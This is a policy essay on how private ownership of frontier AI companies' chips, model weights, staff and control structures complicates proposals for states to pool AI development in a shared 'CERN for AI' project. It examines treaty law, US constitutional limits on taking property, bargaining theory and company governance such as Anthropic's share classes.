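# Private frontier AI companies as obstacles to state-level pooling of AI development

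## What would a shared AI project need, and who owns it?

Under proposals for a shared international AI project, governments would develop advanced AI together instead of competing. Many of these proposals borrow the name of CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European states founded in 1954 and still fund jointly. Governments bought the machines that CERN's physicists use, whereas private companies, mostly in the United States, trained the most capable AI systems on chips that they or other companies own.

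A frontier company trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the time. The American ones with the most computing power are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, which bought Elon Musk's firm xAI. Any government that wants to bring its country's best AI into a shared project has to deal with companies like these.

### What pooling can mean

Pooling means that two or more states put AI resources or development under one shared project. The main forms differ greatly in what they require of companies. In a merged project, the leading developers stop building rival systems and build one, or a few, together. A joint laboratory is a new public institute that works alongside the companies and leaves them as they are. In a partnership between allied states and companies, the firms keep their identity and contribute by agreement, as in the US-led version that *Domestic frontier AI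 regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sets out. A merger requires absorption, the transfer of a company's AI development into a state or international project, but a joint laboratory does not.

The phrase "CERN for AI" can refer to several kinds of project. The Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank, catalogued 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that use it. The discussion around *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reduces the catalogue to four meanings: a publicly funded counterweight to the commercial labs, an international institute that tests models, a way to keep Europe competitive in computing power, and a joint effort to build frontier models. A testing institute needs access to the companies' models. A European computing program mainly needs chips, which it can buy. A joint effort to build frontier models needs nearly everything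 the companies have, unless it starts from nothing. The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) proposes the most centralized version, in which all frontier training runs would move to one facility overseen by a separate inspection agency.

### The merged project in Brundage's version

In a late 2024 blog post, *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, proposed that many countries and companies pool their resources in a single civilian project. The project, possibly spread over several sites, would in time become the leading developer of advanced AI. One argument for it is that the best security engineer and the best safety researcher each help only one firm today, and perhaps not the firm with the strongest model. The other is that a project with a long lead could slow down when safety work fell behind, which is hard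 for any firm in a close race.

The plan has four overlapping steps. Participants begin with secure chips and data centers. At this stage the companies might form a joint venture that shares government-provided power and physical security while each firm keeps its own chips. Next they pool safety work. Staff of one company attack another company's models to find flaws, and the firms merge their separate rules for deciding when a stronger model is safe to train. In the third step they pool what makes models more capable, including computing power, engineers and "algorithmic secrets", the unpublished methods that make training and running a model more efficient. Brundage puts this step late because anything the project invented before it had good security would probably be stolen. Finally, the project shares the results by offering remote access to the strongest AI and releasing weaker versions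 more widely.

Participants could pool their resources gradually. One company might commit 1% of its computing power, a second would match it, the first would go to 3%, and so on, so that no single step exposes anyone to a major commercial or military risk. Brundage would combine these increasing commitments with assurance contracts, which are promises that take effect only when enough others have made them.

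In the ratchet, companies make the deposits themselves. This avoids the ownership problem, because no government has to promise what it does not own, but every important firm must want to join. Brundage expects some to join for revenue or prestige, and some out of conviction. Others might see a shared project as protection against being regulated out of existence or nationalized (having the state take ownership of the company or its assets). This last motive matters only if the companies believe that a government could and would act.

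Brundage, who disclaims legal expertise, suspects that governments would have to give the project special permission under antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors. The proposal also leaves open how anyone would sell what the project invents. That may be the larger difficulty for a company, because it can hardly put a price on its contribution before it knows which products it will still be allowed to sell.

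### A laboratory beside the companies

A joint laboratory spares governments most of this bargaining. The version that Chatham House, the London foreign-affairs institute, examined would be an intergovernmental body for safety research with its own computing infrastructure. CERN's constitution fits that purpose. Each member state has one vote on CERN's council and sends two delegates, one for the government and one for science. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* lists purely public funding as one reason for CERN's success, because it protects decisions from private interests. A laboratory that copied CERN faithfully would therefore give no seat to the companies that own the most advanced AI systems.

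Chatham House considers it unlikely that an independent body would control the most capable AI systems. It would depend on companies for information about them, including data and design details that the companies want to keep private. Some tests might require a copy of the model, which a company has commercial and security reasons to refuse. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes an "AI Safety Project" with the same dependence, modelled on CERN, whose researchers would receive access to advanced models. This would be separate from a "Frontier AI Collaborative", a public-private partnership to spread access to the technology.

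A shared laboratory could try to build strong models of its own. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* proposes a European one that would give leading researchers ample resources and the freedom to build trustworthy AI systems. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* predicts that a new public lab would stay two or three model generations behind unless private companies paused development. It also argues that merging the existing labs would be far harder than founding a new institution. If both judgments are right, the form of pooling that is easiest for governments to set up would exclude the best AI.

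### What frontier development takes

Training and running a frontier model takes chips, data centers and electricity. It also takes data, unpublished methods and people who understand them. Training produces model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and anyone with the weights and enough chips can run it. Customer revenue also matters because it helps pay for everything else.

Hardware is the easiest part to trace. *AI Chip Owners*, a dataset from the research group Epoch AI, uses sellers' accounts and analysts' reports to estimate who holds the world's AI chips. The other rows of the table are based on how American companies ordinarily hold such assets.

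| Input | Who owns or controls it in the United States | What a transfer would run into |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Mostly Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle; also SpaceX and specialist cloud firms such as CoreWeave | Rental contracts with AI developers; lenders' claims where chips serve as collateral (Epoch AI) |
| Data centers | The same companies, property developers and outside investors, sometimes in joint ventures | Several owners for one site |
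| Electricity | Private utilities and generators, public power bodies, some companies' own gas turbines | Other customers on the same grid; state regulators |
| Model weights | The company that trained the model | Copies on cloud companies' machines |
| Unpublished methods | The company, as trade secrets | Much of the knowledge is in employees' heads |
| Skilled staff | Nobody; the company has employment contracts | Each person can resign |
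| Data | A mixture of company collections, licensed material, users' conversations and web pages in which others hold copyright | Licenses and privacy terms that may not cover a new holder |
| Customer revenue | The company that sells the service | Customers can leave |

A government that obtained only a model's weights, which are a file and easy to move, would have that model as it stood on one date. Building its successor would also take methods and people. Brundage points out that new capabilities at one company fairly often surprise the staff of others, which suggests that each firm knows things the rest do not. This supports merging several firms, since any single one would bring in only part of the knowledge.

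AI companies earn revenue from the same hardware that a shared project would need for research. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes a loop in which investment buys better machines, the machines produce more capable AI, and the AI attracts users and more investment. Serving those users also takes computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used about half of its computing power in 2025 for research and training and about half to serve its roughly one billion users. A shared project that used all of OpenAI's capacity for research would shut down the service that helps pay for it. If the project kept the service running, it would have about half the capacity left for research.

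### Owners and tenants

The company that owns a model often does not own the chips underneath. Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a standard AI processor) that would do the same work. Its median estimates for December 2025 look like this beside the owners of the hardware:

| Developer | Computing power in use, H100-equivalents | Who owns most of the chips |
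|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Google, its parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Meta, its parent company |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | SpaceX, in part with outside investors |

These estimates are uncertain, above all for Google DeepMind, where the true figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million, because Google does not publish how it divides its chips between its own lab, its other products and its cloud customers. This uncertainty does not affect the distinction between companies that own their hardware and those that rent it. Under Brundage's ratchet, OpenAI's initial 1% would have been about 17,000 H100-equivalents, nearly all of it on other companies' hardware. Whether OpenAI could pass that capacity on to an international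 project would depend on its rental contracts.

An AI company can rent computing power through more than one intermediary. Epoch AI's dataset of computing clusters describes a plan for the large Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, in which Oracle leases the cluster and subleases it to Microsoft, which rents it to OpenAI. Competitors also supply one another. Google provides much of Anthropic's computing power, and SpaceX has begun to rent capacity to both Anthropic and Google. An agreement with Anthropic alone would therefore bring in its weights and methods, but the project would still depend on computing capacity rented from Anthropic's rivals.

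A project that combined all five developers would still lack most of the world's AI chips. The median estimates for the five add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported a world total above 15 million in January 2026, so the five used about two fifths of it at most. If the frontier companies merged, they would still have to deal with the cloud companies, which could rent the remaining chips to somebody else.

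### How much is in public hands

In 2019 governments owned the largest machines, such as Summit at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, which cost about $200 million in 2025 money. In the worldwide dataset of AI clusters in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, companies' share of the total computing power rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%. The rest had mixed owners or funding. The leading company systems grew 2.7-fold each year and the leading public ones 1.9-fold, which compounds to about an eightfold difference over six years. By March 2025 the largest known public machine, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, had 22% of the performance of xAI's Colossus, whose hardware cost an estimated $7 billion.

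This dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI clusters, so one added system can shift the percentages. It probably understates the companies' share, because governments publish more about their machines than firms do. Epoch AI's later estimates, which are based on chip sales instead of a list of known clusters, also show ownership concentrated in a few firms. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* puts the combined share of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone holds around a quarter of the AI computing power that manufacturers have sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, and about three quarters of Google's computing power comes from chips it designed itself.

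The US government is still buying supercomputers. Its Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy program that applies AI to science, got its first, Lux, in November 2026 (Amir, *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*, 2026). Lux entered the TOP500 list of supercomputers in 14th place and is one of two machines in a $1 billion deal between the department and the chipmaker AMD (Roach, *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*, 2026). That rank overstates its standing as an AI machine, because the TOP500 measures the high-precision arithmetic used in scientific simulation and many company clusters never enter. Two more systems, Mission and Vision, are to follow at Los Alamos in New Mexico. The Department of Energy's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026) names Hewlett Packard Enterprise as the builder and Nvidia as the supplier of the computing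 platform, so the government depends on private firms even for the machines it owns.

The difference in scale is clearest in spending. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts AI capital spending (on chips, data centers and other lasting equipment) at close to $1 trillion a year, most of it by large technology companies. OpenAI alone has committed about $50 billion to computing power in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Burt (2026), in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*, described a federal start of $5 billion, a tenth of OpenAI's commitment for the year.

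Public bodies can also rent private computing power, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* rightly cautions that ownership is not the same as access. A government with a cloud contract can run a great deal of AI, but it has only the rights in that contract, and it could contribute only those rights to a project shared with other states.

### Who signs and who owns

The parties to a pooling agreement are states. The United States government owns scientific supercomputers, land and some power plants, and it has a large budget, but it owns no known frontier model. The weights and methods belong to the frontier companies. Most of the chips belong to a handful of technology firms, several of which compete with the developers they supply. Investors and lenders have claims on some of the buildings, and the engineers can choose their employers. Brundage sees this as a difference from nuclear technology,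 which began inside governments, whereas AI was "born" private. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) treats how even a centralized American project could bring in other developers, at home or abroad, as an open research question. A state that promises its country's frontier AI to a shared project is promising mostly other people's property, and it can deliver only if the owners agree, if it buys them out, or if its law lets it compel them.

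## Can a state promise other states what its companies own?

A government can sign a treaty about property it doesn't own, and the treaty still binds the state. The difficulty comes later, when the government has to carry out the treaty. How difficult that is depends on whether the government promised to hand over assets, to make its companies act in a certain way, or to refrain from something and stop its companies from doing it too.

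### Refraining, acting and handing over

A promise to refrain requires the least of a government. Suppose two states agree that nobody on their territory will train a model above a certain size. To keep that promise, each state needs a law against such training, inspectors who can detect it and courts that will punish it, but neither needs to own a data center. Barnett and Scher favor a promise of this kind, an international halt on frontier AI development. They expect it to be hard to put in place, but the problems they list, such as winning political support and monitoring chips, would mostly remain even if governments owned every AI company.

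Stopping an activity can also cost the government less than taking it over. In 1942 the U.S. War Production Board ordered nonessential gold mines to close, and the owners sued for compensation. The Supreme Court rejected their claim in 1958 because the government had neither occupied nor used the mines. But the wartime setting helped the government's case, and courts might be more likely to require compensation for a permanent peacetime ban on a company's main business.

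States also make promises about how their companies will behave. One model is Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, reprinted in SSI's *SPS International Agreements*. It says states "bear international responsibility" for national activities in space, including private ones, and requires private activities to have "authorization and continuing supervision" by the appropriate state. The United States does not own SpaceX's rockets, but it has duties to other governments over how the company uses them, which it meets by licensing launches.

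Lawyers disagree about how far this responsibility goes. Völkerrechtsblog's *129 words and the weight of worlds* contrasts the traditional reading, under which states are responsible for private space activity in general, with a narrower one that covers only activities attributable to the state under the ordinary rules of state responsibility. An AI treaty modeled on Article VI would have to settle which reading applies. Under the narrower one, a company could cause harm abroad without putting its government in breach, if the government had supervised it properly.

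A government could use the same method to promise that its frontier companies will report accidents or let a joint laboratory test their models before release. But although a regulator can ground a rocket, it cannot make engineers design a better one. If the law required a company to contribute research to a shared project, its staff could send their second-best ideas without breaking any rule an inspector could enforce. Some earlier projects brought companies in directly. Members of the satellite organization Intelsat, for example, could each name a designated operator, a public or private body that took part on the state's behalf.

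A state that promises to hand over its companies' assets must first obtain them from their owners, but it can keep a promise about its companies' conduct through regulation alone. A joint laboratory could manage with promises about conduct, while a merged project also depends on companies handing over their model weights. If a company refused, the American government might try to compel it under the Defense Production Act, the 1950 law that lets the president direct some private production for national defense. A merged project would also need the state to promise that the company will stop training its own models, because the company could otherwise continue after handing over a copy of its weights.

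### What a signature commits a state to

The general rules come from the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). Article 26 requires parties to perform their treaties in good faith, and under Article 27 a party "may not invoke the provisions of its internal law as justification" for failing to perform. If the American government promised other states a company's model weights and a judge then blocked the transfer, the United States would be in breach even if the judge had applied American law correctly.

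Article 46 contains a narrow exception. A state can escape a treaty if its consent violated a fundamental rule of its own law about who may conclude treaties, and if the violation would have been evident to any other state acting normally and in good faith. This might cover a treaty signed by an official who plainly had no authority, but not a legislature's later refusal to pay the owners, which concerns performance of the treaty rather than consent to it. A partner state could hardly plead factual error under Article 48 either, because that article excludes cases where the circumstances should have put the state on notice, and it is well known that American AI companies are private.

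The United States has never ratified the Vienna Convention. Its courts and executive branch still treat most of these rules as customary law, meaning law that binds states through their general practice, according to *International Law and Agreements* (2023), a guide for members of Congress by lawyers at the Congressional Research Service.

The remedies for breach are weak. If one of two parties violates an essential provision, Article 60 lets the other suspend or end the treaty. That frees the other state from its own obligations, but it still doesn't have the model. The company has not breached the treaty because it is not a party to it, and it owes only what its own country's law or its contracts require. Article 27 therefore gives a government a strong reason not to promise what it cannot deliver, but no new way to deliver it.

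### The American steps

In American usage, a treaty is an agreement that the president ratifies after two thirds of the Senate approves it. The Senate can attach conditions, which the president must accept to ratify the treaty. If all hundred senators voted, 34 could block a pooling treaty.

More than 90% of US international agreements are executive agreements, according to estimates cited by the Congressional Research Service. These bind the country under international law without the Senate's two-thirds consent. The president can make some alone, under the constitutional powers of the office, and others under an earlier treaty. Both houses of Congress approve the rest through ordinary legislation, as they did for the North American Free Trade Agreement. Courts have never settled which subjects require a treaty. An agreement that the president made alone would be a poor basis for pooling,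 because lower courts have held that it yields to a conflicting federal statute on matters that the Constitution assigns to Congress, and these include the spending and commerce that pooling involves.

Whichever form the president chose, Congress would probably have to pass implementing legislation, the domestic law that many agreements need before a state can carry them out. Lower courts have reasoned that a treaty cannot by itself spend federal money or create crimes, since those powers belong to Congress. A treaty that required the government to pay owners for their models and punish firms for withholding them would therefore need both a statute and an appropriation, the act by which Congress releases money.

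Whether Congress has a duty to pass such laws has been in dispute since 1796, when Alexander Hamilton argued that the House of Representatives had to fund the Jay Treaty with Britain and James Madison argued that it could deliberate and refuse. No court has decided the question. If Congress refused, the United States would break its promise to its partners, and American judges would have no law they could use to make a company comply.

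A treaty gives Congress extra power in one area, matters that the Tenth Amendment otherwise reserves to the individual American states. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the Supreme Court upheld a statute that carried out a treaty protecting birds that migrate between the United States and Canada. Two lower courts had rejected similar statutes passed before the treaty because they intruded on the states' reserved powers. The Supreme Court held that Congress could pass laws to carry out a valid treaty even on such matters. A pooling project would touch several of them, including land use, local power supply and the state charters under which companies exist.

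Congress would probably need the treaty-implementing power recognized in *Holland* only as a fallback, since it can already regulate much of what AI companies do as interstate commerce. That power is also less secure than it used to be. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), two justices wanted to abandon *Holland*'s reasoning. The majority left it standing but read a law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention narrowly, so that it did not cover an ordinary local crime. Some scholars argue that *Holland* does not extend to executive agreements, which would be a reason to seek a treaty even though Senate approval is harder to get.

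*Holland* concerns the division of power between Washington and the states. It does not reduce owners' rights, as *Reid v. Covert* (1957) makes clear. Military courts had tried two American women for murder, without a jury, while they were living with their soldier husbands in Britain and Japan. The government defended the trials as a way to meet its obligations under agreements with those countries. A plurality of four U.S. Supreme Court justices held that no foreign agreement can give any branch of government power "free from the restraints of the Constitution", a principle the full Court later called well established. The plurality distinguished *Holland* because it had involved only the Tenth Amendment and no specific constitutional prohibition.

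One of those restraints is the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay just compensation, normally market value, when it takes private property. In *Seery v. United States* (1955), the subject of the legal comment *Executive agreements and emanations from the fifth amendment*, Maria Jeritza Seery sought payment for property in Austria that American forces had taken over. The government argued, among other things, that an executive agreement with Austria had settled her claim, but the Court of Claims held that such an agreement could not remove a constitutional right.

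According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Responses to International Conflict and Terrorism*, courts have seldom protected owners by limiting the government's responses to foreign threats, and have done so chiefly when it pressed private property into military service away from the actual theater of war. In a case that followed the release of the American hostages in Iran, the U.S. Supreme Court (1981) held that the president owed creditors nothing for canceling court orders that had frozen Iranian assets for their benefit. A frontier company would have a much stronger claim than those creditors, because it owns its weights outright, while they had only a revocable hold on another country's property.

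A state that forces a company to keep operating may also have to compensate those who lose money as a result. In a 1974 case about the bankrupt railroads of the northeastern United States, creditors complained that a rescue law made Penn Central run trains at a loss and so used up what was left of their property. The U.S. Supreme Court held that they could sue for compensation because Congress had not shown an intention to prevent such suits. An AI pooling law that did not mention payment could likewise leave the government owing compensation it had not estimated.

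### The company as a party to the negotiation

In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, the political scientist Robert Putnam (1988) described international negotiation as a two-level game. At Level I, governments bargain with one another. At Level II, each government has to win support at home for the result. A country's "win-set" is the set of agreements its domestic groups would accept in a simple yes-or-no vote. Two governments can reach a lasting deal only where their win-sets overlap.

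Putnam's idea of ratification includes any domestic decision, formal or informal, that an agreement needs to take effect, not just a vote in parliament. If a debtor government accepts an austerity program from the International Monetary Fund and the country's unions withhold their cooperation, ratification has failed. Frontier companies could be in the same position as those unions. Their lobbyists could help assemble the 34 senators needed to block a treaty. Even if the companies lost that vote, their lawyers could sue over the transfer and their engineers could resign.

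Much of the theory of cooperation is about states that cheat because they benefit from it. Putnam distinguishes this from "involuntary defection", in which a government wants to keep its promise but cannot. In the 1960s, American negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule called the American Selling Price, but Congress would not approve the change. Japan's prime minister Eisaku Sato could not keep a promise he made to President Nixon about textile exports. A government's promise to pool what a company owns has the same weakness. If the government breaks it, a partner may find it hard to tell whether the government was unable to deliver or had changed its mind and was blaming the company.

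Frontier companies have two advantages at Level II. First, groups that bear concentrated costs tend to have special influence over ratification, and few costs are more concentrated than the loss of a firm's main product. Second, groups that lose little without an agreement will accept fewer agreements, and a leading company keeps its models, customers and staff if there is none. As Brundage suggests, a credible prospect of strict regulation or nationalization could make having no agreement less attractive to some firms.

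Putnam also found that domestic division can help an agreement, so the theory does not make every company an obstacle. At the Bonn economic summit of 1978, Chancellor Helmut Schmidt of Germany "let himself be pushed" into a spending program that he privately wanted but could not easily have passed alone. Similarly, companies that are falling behind might welcome a merged project that gave them the leader's methods, and an administration that already wanted more control over AI could cite foreign demands as its reason. But the company with the strongest model matters most for pooling and has the least to gain from it.

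### The price of a deal

A hypothetical example shows how a company can prevent an agreement that would benefit both states. Pooling is worth $150 billion each to states A and B, but it costs A's frontier company $200 billion. A has to compensate the company, and each dollar of compensation costs A's public $1.20, because taxes do some economic damage and payments to a rich company are unpopular.

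Full compensation of 200 therefore costs A's public 240. Since A gains only 150 from pooling, it needs a transfer of at least 90 from B. B will pay up to 150, which is what pooling is worth to it, so a deal is possible and the two governments can bargain over the 60 in between. If the company holds out for 260, the cost to A's public rises to 312 and A needs at least 162, which is more than B will pay, so there is no deal.

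| Company's price | Cost to A's public | Transfer A needs | Most B will pay | Deal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 240 | 90 | 150 | Yes |
| 240 | 288 | 138 | 150 | Yes, with 12 to spare |
| 250 | 300 | 150 | 150 | Just |
| 260 | 312 | 162 | 150 | No |

The two states can pay the company up to 250, their combined gain of 300 divided by 1.20, before the deal costs them more than they gain. The limit would be the same if B paid its share directly and spared A's taxpayers, as long as each dollar also cost B's public 1.20.

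Up to that limit, a stubborn company can be useful to A's negotiators. Putnam observes that a small win-set strengthens a negotiator, who can truthfully say that a more generous offer would never pass at home. At a price of 240, A can demand 138 from B, which leaves B a gain of only 12, and the extra money goes to the company. But neither the company nor A knows exactly what pooling is worth to B, so they may ask for too much and end up with nothing.

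B's doubts about delivery also affect the price. Suppose B has to pay in advance and could not get the money back. If B thinks A is 60% likely to deliver, the promise is worth 90 to B, which just meets A's minimum when the company asks for 200. At 50%, the promise is worth 75 and there is no deal, even though the company has asked for no more than its real loss. Payment on delivery would protect B, but A would then have to find the whole 200 first, without knowing whether the project would go ahead.

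The 1.20 and the other figures are invented, and real governments would struggle to estimate any of them. The example also assumes that A needs the company's consent. If A could lawfully take the assets at a price set by a court, the company could not insist on 260. Having that power would strengthen A's bargaining position even if A never used it. But the engineers could still leave, so the assets A took might be worth less than 150 to either state.

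### Checking the promise

Before paying, B would want to know whether A can keep its promise. For the United States, some of the evidence is public. A law Congress passed in December 2022 requires the secretary of state to publish the text of most international agreements online, cite the legal authority for each, and identify any new statute or regulation needed to carry it out. This would show B whether an American promise still depended on Congress. But the deadline is 120 days after an agreement takes effect, which is too late for a partner deciding whether to sign. The law also exempts classified agreements and certain military ones, which could easily include agreements about frontier AI.

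B would do better to insist that the domestic steps come first. The Vienna Convention allows parties to choose how and when their treaty enters into force, so they could delay it until Congress had passed the statute and appropriated the money, and the company had signed a contract. If the company rents its chips, B should also ask for its cloud providers' written consent. Together, these conditions would resolve several of the largest uncertainties before B paid anything.

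Documents cannot settle the political questions, and governments are bad at judging one another's domestic politics. Putnam reports that the negotiators at the Bonn summit usually judged it wrongly. Before the summit President Carter, under foreign pressure to free domestic oil prices, sent Senator Robert Byrd to Germany to help convince Schmidt that immediate decontrol was impossible but that decontrol by 1981 was feasible. A government offering a company's models could bring the company's executives and main investors to the talks for the same purpose. Even if the executives agreed, they could not promise that the company's researchers would stay. In 1977 the International Monetary Fund consulted Italian unions and left-wing leaders directly and reshaped its loan terms to win them over, but the Communist Party's support later collapsed because of a conflict inside the party.

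Once a state has made such a promise, the most obvious threat to it is a change of government. American presidents have long withdrawn from treaties without asking Congress, and in 2020 the Justice Department claimed that Congress may not restrict this power. Congress can also override a treaty within American law by passing a later statute that conflicts with it, although the country's obligation to its partners continues. Where a treaty has no withdrawal clause but its nature implies a right to leave, the Vienna Convention requires at least twelve months' notice. An AI model from the start of that period could be well behind newer ones by the end.

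If a state withdraws, what its partners keep depends on what it had promised. A new American president cannot reliably get the weights back once B has a copy, so sharing weights is both the hardest promise to make and the hardest to undo once fulfilled. Access to future models, supervision of companies and bans on training all need continuing support and could end with an election. This favors Brundage's gradual ratchet, in which each side risks only its latest small contribution.

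A lawsuit that seeks only compensation may add to the cost of the transfer but leaves it standing, whereas an owner who shows that the government had no power to take the property can stop the transfer altogether. In *Reid v. Covert*, private litigants undid part of an American arrangement with a foreign government. The United States had told Britain that American military courts would try soldiers' dependents, and after the ruling those courts could not try the women in the case. B could reduce the risk by making payment conditional on a final court decision, though that might take years.

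If the company is sold, a statute that applies to anyone holding the weights still applies, but a contract needs a clause that binds successors. Selling to a foreign investor would not reduce what the government owes for taking the company's property, because under the U.S. Supreme Court's *Russian Volunteer Fleet v. United States* (1931) owners from friendly countries are also due full value. The greater risk is that the company sells its assets separately, moving its weights or its best research team to a country where A's law does not apply. Before relying on A's promise, B would want A to have the power to approve such sales in advance.

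## Do frontier companies resist absorption, and by what means?

A government that needs a company's consent, or at least its cooperation, has to take the company's wishes into account. American frontier companies spend heavily to influence the rules that govern them. It is much harder to show that they have campaigned against absorption, partly because the US government has not yet tried to absorb them.

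### What each group would lose

Shareholders would lose their claim on future profits. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) values OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each. Cash could compensate shareholders if both sides agreed on a price, but they would probably disagree because much of the value depends on models that nobody has trained yet.

Founders would lose money and control. Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders owns about 240 million ordinary shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). A fund inside the company holds 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the total, so there are roughly 17 billion shares and each founder owns about 1.4%. At a valuation of $1 trillion, that stake would be worth about $14 billion. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, so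 each would keep about $3 billion from a full cash buyout. Founders in that position may care more about controlling the technology than about the price, and a government cannot compensate them for losing that control.

Employees would lose shares and perhaps salary, but they can leave. They also don't always agree with their employers. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to slow automated AI development. Some signatories might welcome a shared project, although the letter did not ask for one.

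Lenders and suppliers depend on the company's promises to pay. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic has $417 billion in future leases for computing power and infrastructure. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. If a shared project took the models and staff but left the leases, the cloud companies would have a tenant with no income. However, they might be the easiest group to satisfy, because a project that took over the leases with a government guarantee would be a safer tenant than a young company.

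### Who would have to agree at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which it filed in October to sell shares to the public, describes the company's control structure. Anthropic has five classes of stock, which separate voting power from financial interest.

| Class | Holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
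| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on most matters | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

Suppose the US government offered to buy Anthropic's models, methods and contracts for an international project. Anthropic is registered in Delaware, where a company needs the approval of its board and of a majority of its voting stock to sell substantially all its assets. Directors chosen by the trust could stop the sale at the board. If they approved it, the founders' single share would be enough to decide the shareholder vote, so four of the seven founders could block or approve the sale whatever the public shareholders wanted. Only if the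 founders could not reach a majority would the public shareholders decide, because the founders' share would then follow the split in the public vote.

A smaller request might need fewer approvals. If the project wanted only a copy of one model, the contract might not count as a sale of substantially all assets, so the board could probably approve it without a shareholder vote.

The trust could be a relatively sympathetic partner for a government. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company, and they include Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. That duty would give them legal cover to accept less than the highest price from a project they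 thought safer, or to refuse a generous offer from one they thought dangerous.

On Mowshowitz's reading, however, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and it will run the company only after enough founders leave. The founders' share expires once fewer than three of them have remained in their holding company for 90 days. A government whose plan drove most of the founders out would have to deal with the trust and the public shareholders instead.

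A government also could not gain control by buying shares on the stock market. Even if it bought every Class A share, including the founders' own, it would have 49.9% of the votes, and issuing new stock cannot dilute the founders' 50.1%. Such founder control is common in the industry. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Mark Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes at Meta. A handful of people would therefore decide whether several frontier companies consent to a deal, which would be quick to reach if they favored it and very hard if they did not.

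Staff loyalty may matter more than formal control. In November 2023 the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days the board agreed to reinstate him. A government that won over every director and trustee could still face the same threat from employees.

### What the companies have offered

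The most explicit promise by a frontier company to give way to another project is in OpenAI's 2018 Charter. OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, but said a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

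A government could not have relied on the Charter's promise to help another project. OpenAI would have judged whether a project was safe and close enough to success, and a project led by another company could have qualified as easily as a public one. The Charter also doesn't provide for a transfer of ownership, so OpenAI could have lent engineers to the other project while keeping its models, customers and shareholders. And the promise applied only if OpenAI was behind, whereas a merged project most needs the company that is ahead.

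In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited the clause as one of the ways the company had tried to keep its incentives in line with a good outcome. Another was a cap on shareholders' returns, which the company has since abandoned. Its April 2026 principles no longer mention stepping aside, according to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*.

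OpenAI's leaders came closer to endorsing absorption in May 2023. In *Governance of superintelligence*, Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and its then chief scientist Ilya Sutskever argued that the leading developers would need some coordination. They suggested that major governments could set up a project that many existing efforts would join, or that developers could agree to limit how much AI capability grows each year. They also expected the most advanced work to need an international inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy. They did not say who would own the joint project, whether anyone would pay the companies or whether the companies would continue to exist.

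Their proposals in late 2026 are more detailed about limits and leave out the joint project. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators embedded in the companies, and would let the government block risky training. A developer might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic (2026) had already argued in July, when announcing a donation to an advocacy group, that governments should be able to fine developers and to slow or block the release of dangerous models. According to Mowshowitz, however, Anthropic will adopt only the embedded evaluators on its own and wants the other measures to apply to the whole industry.

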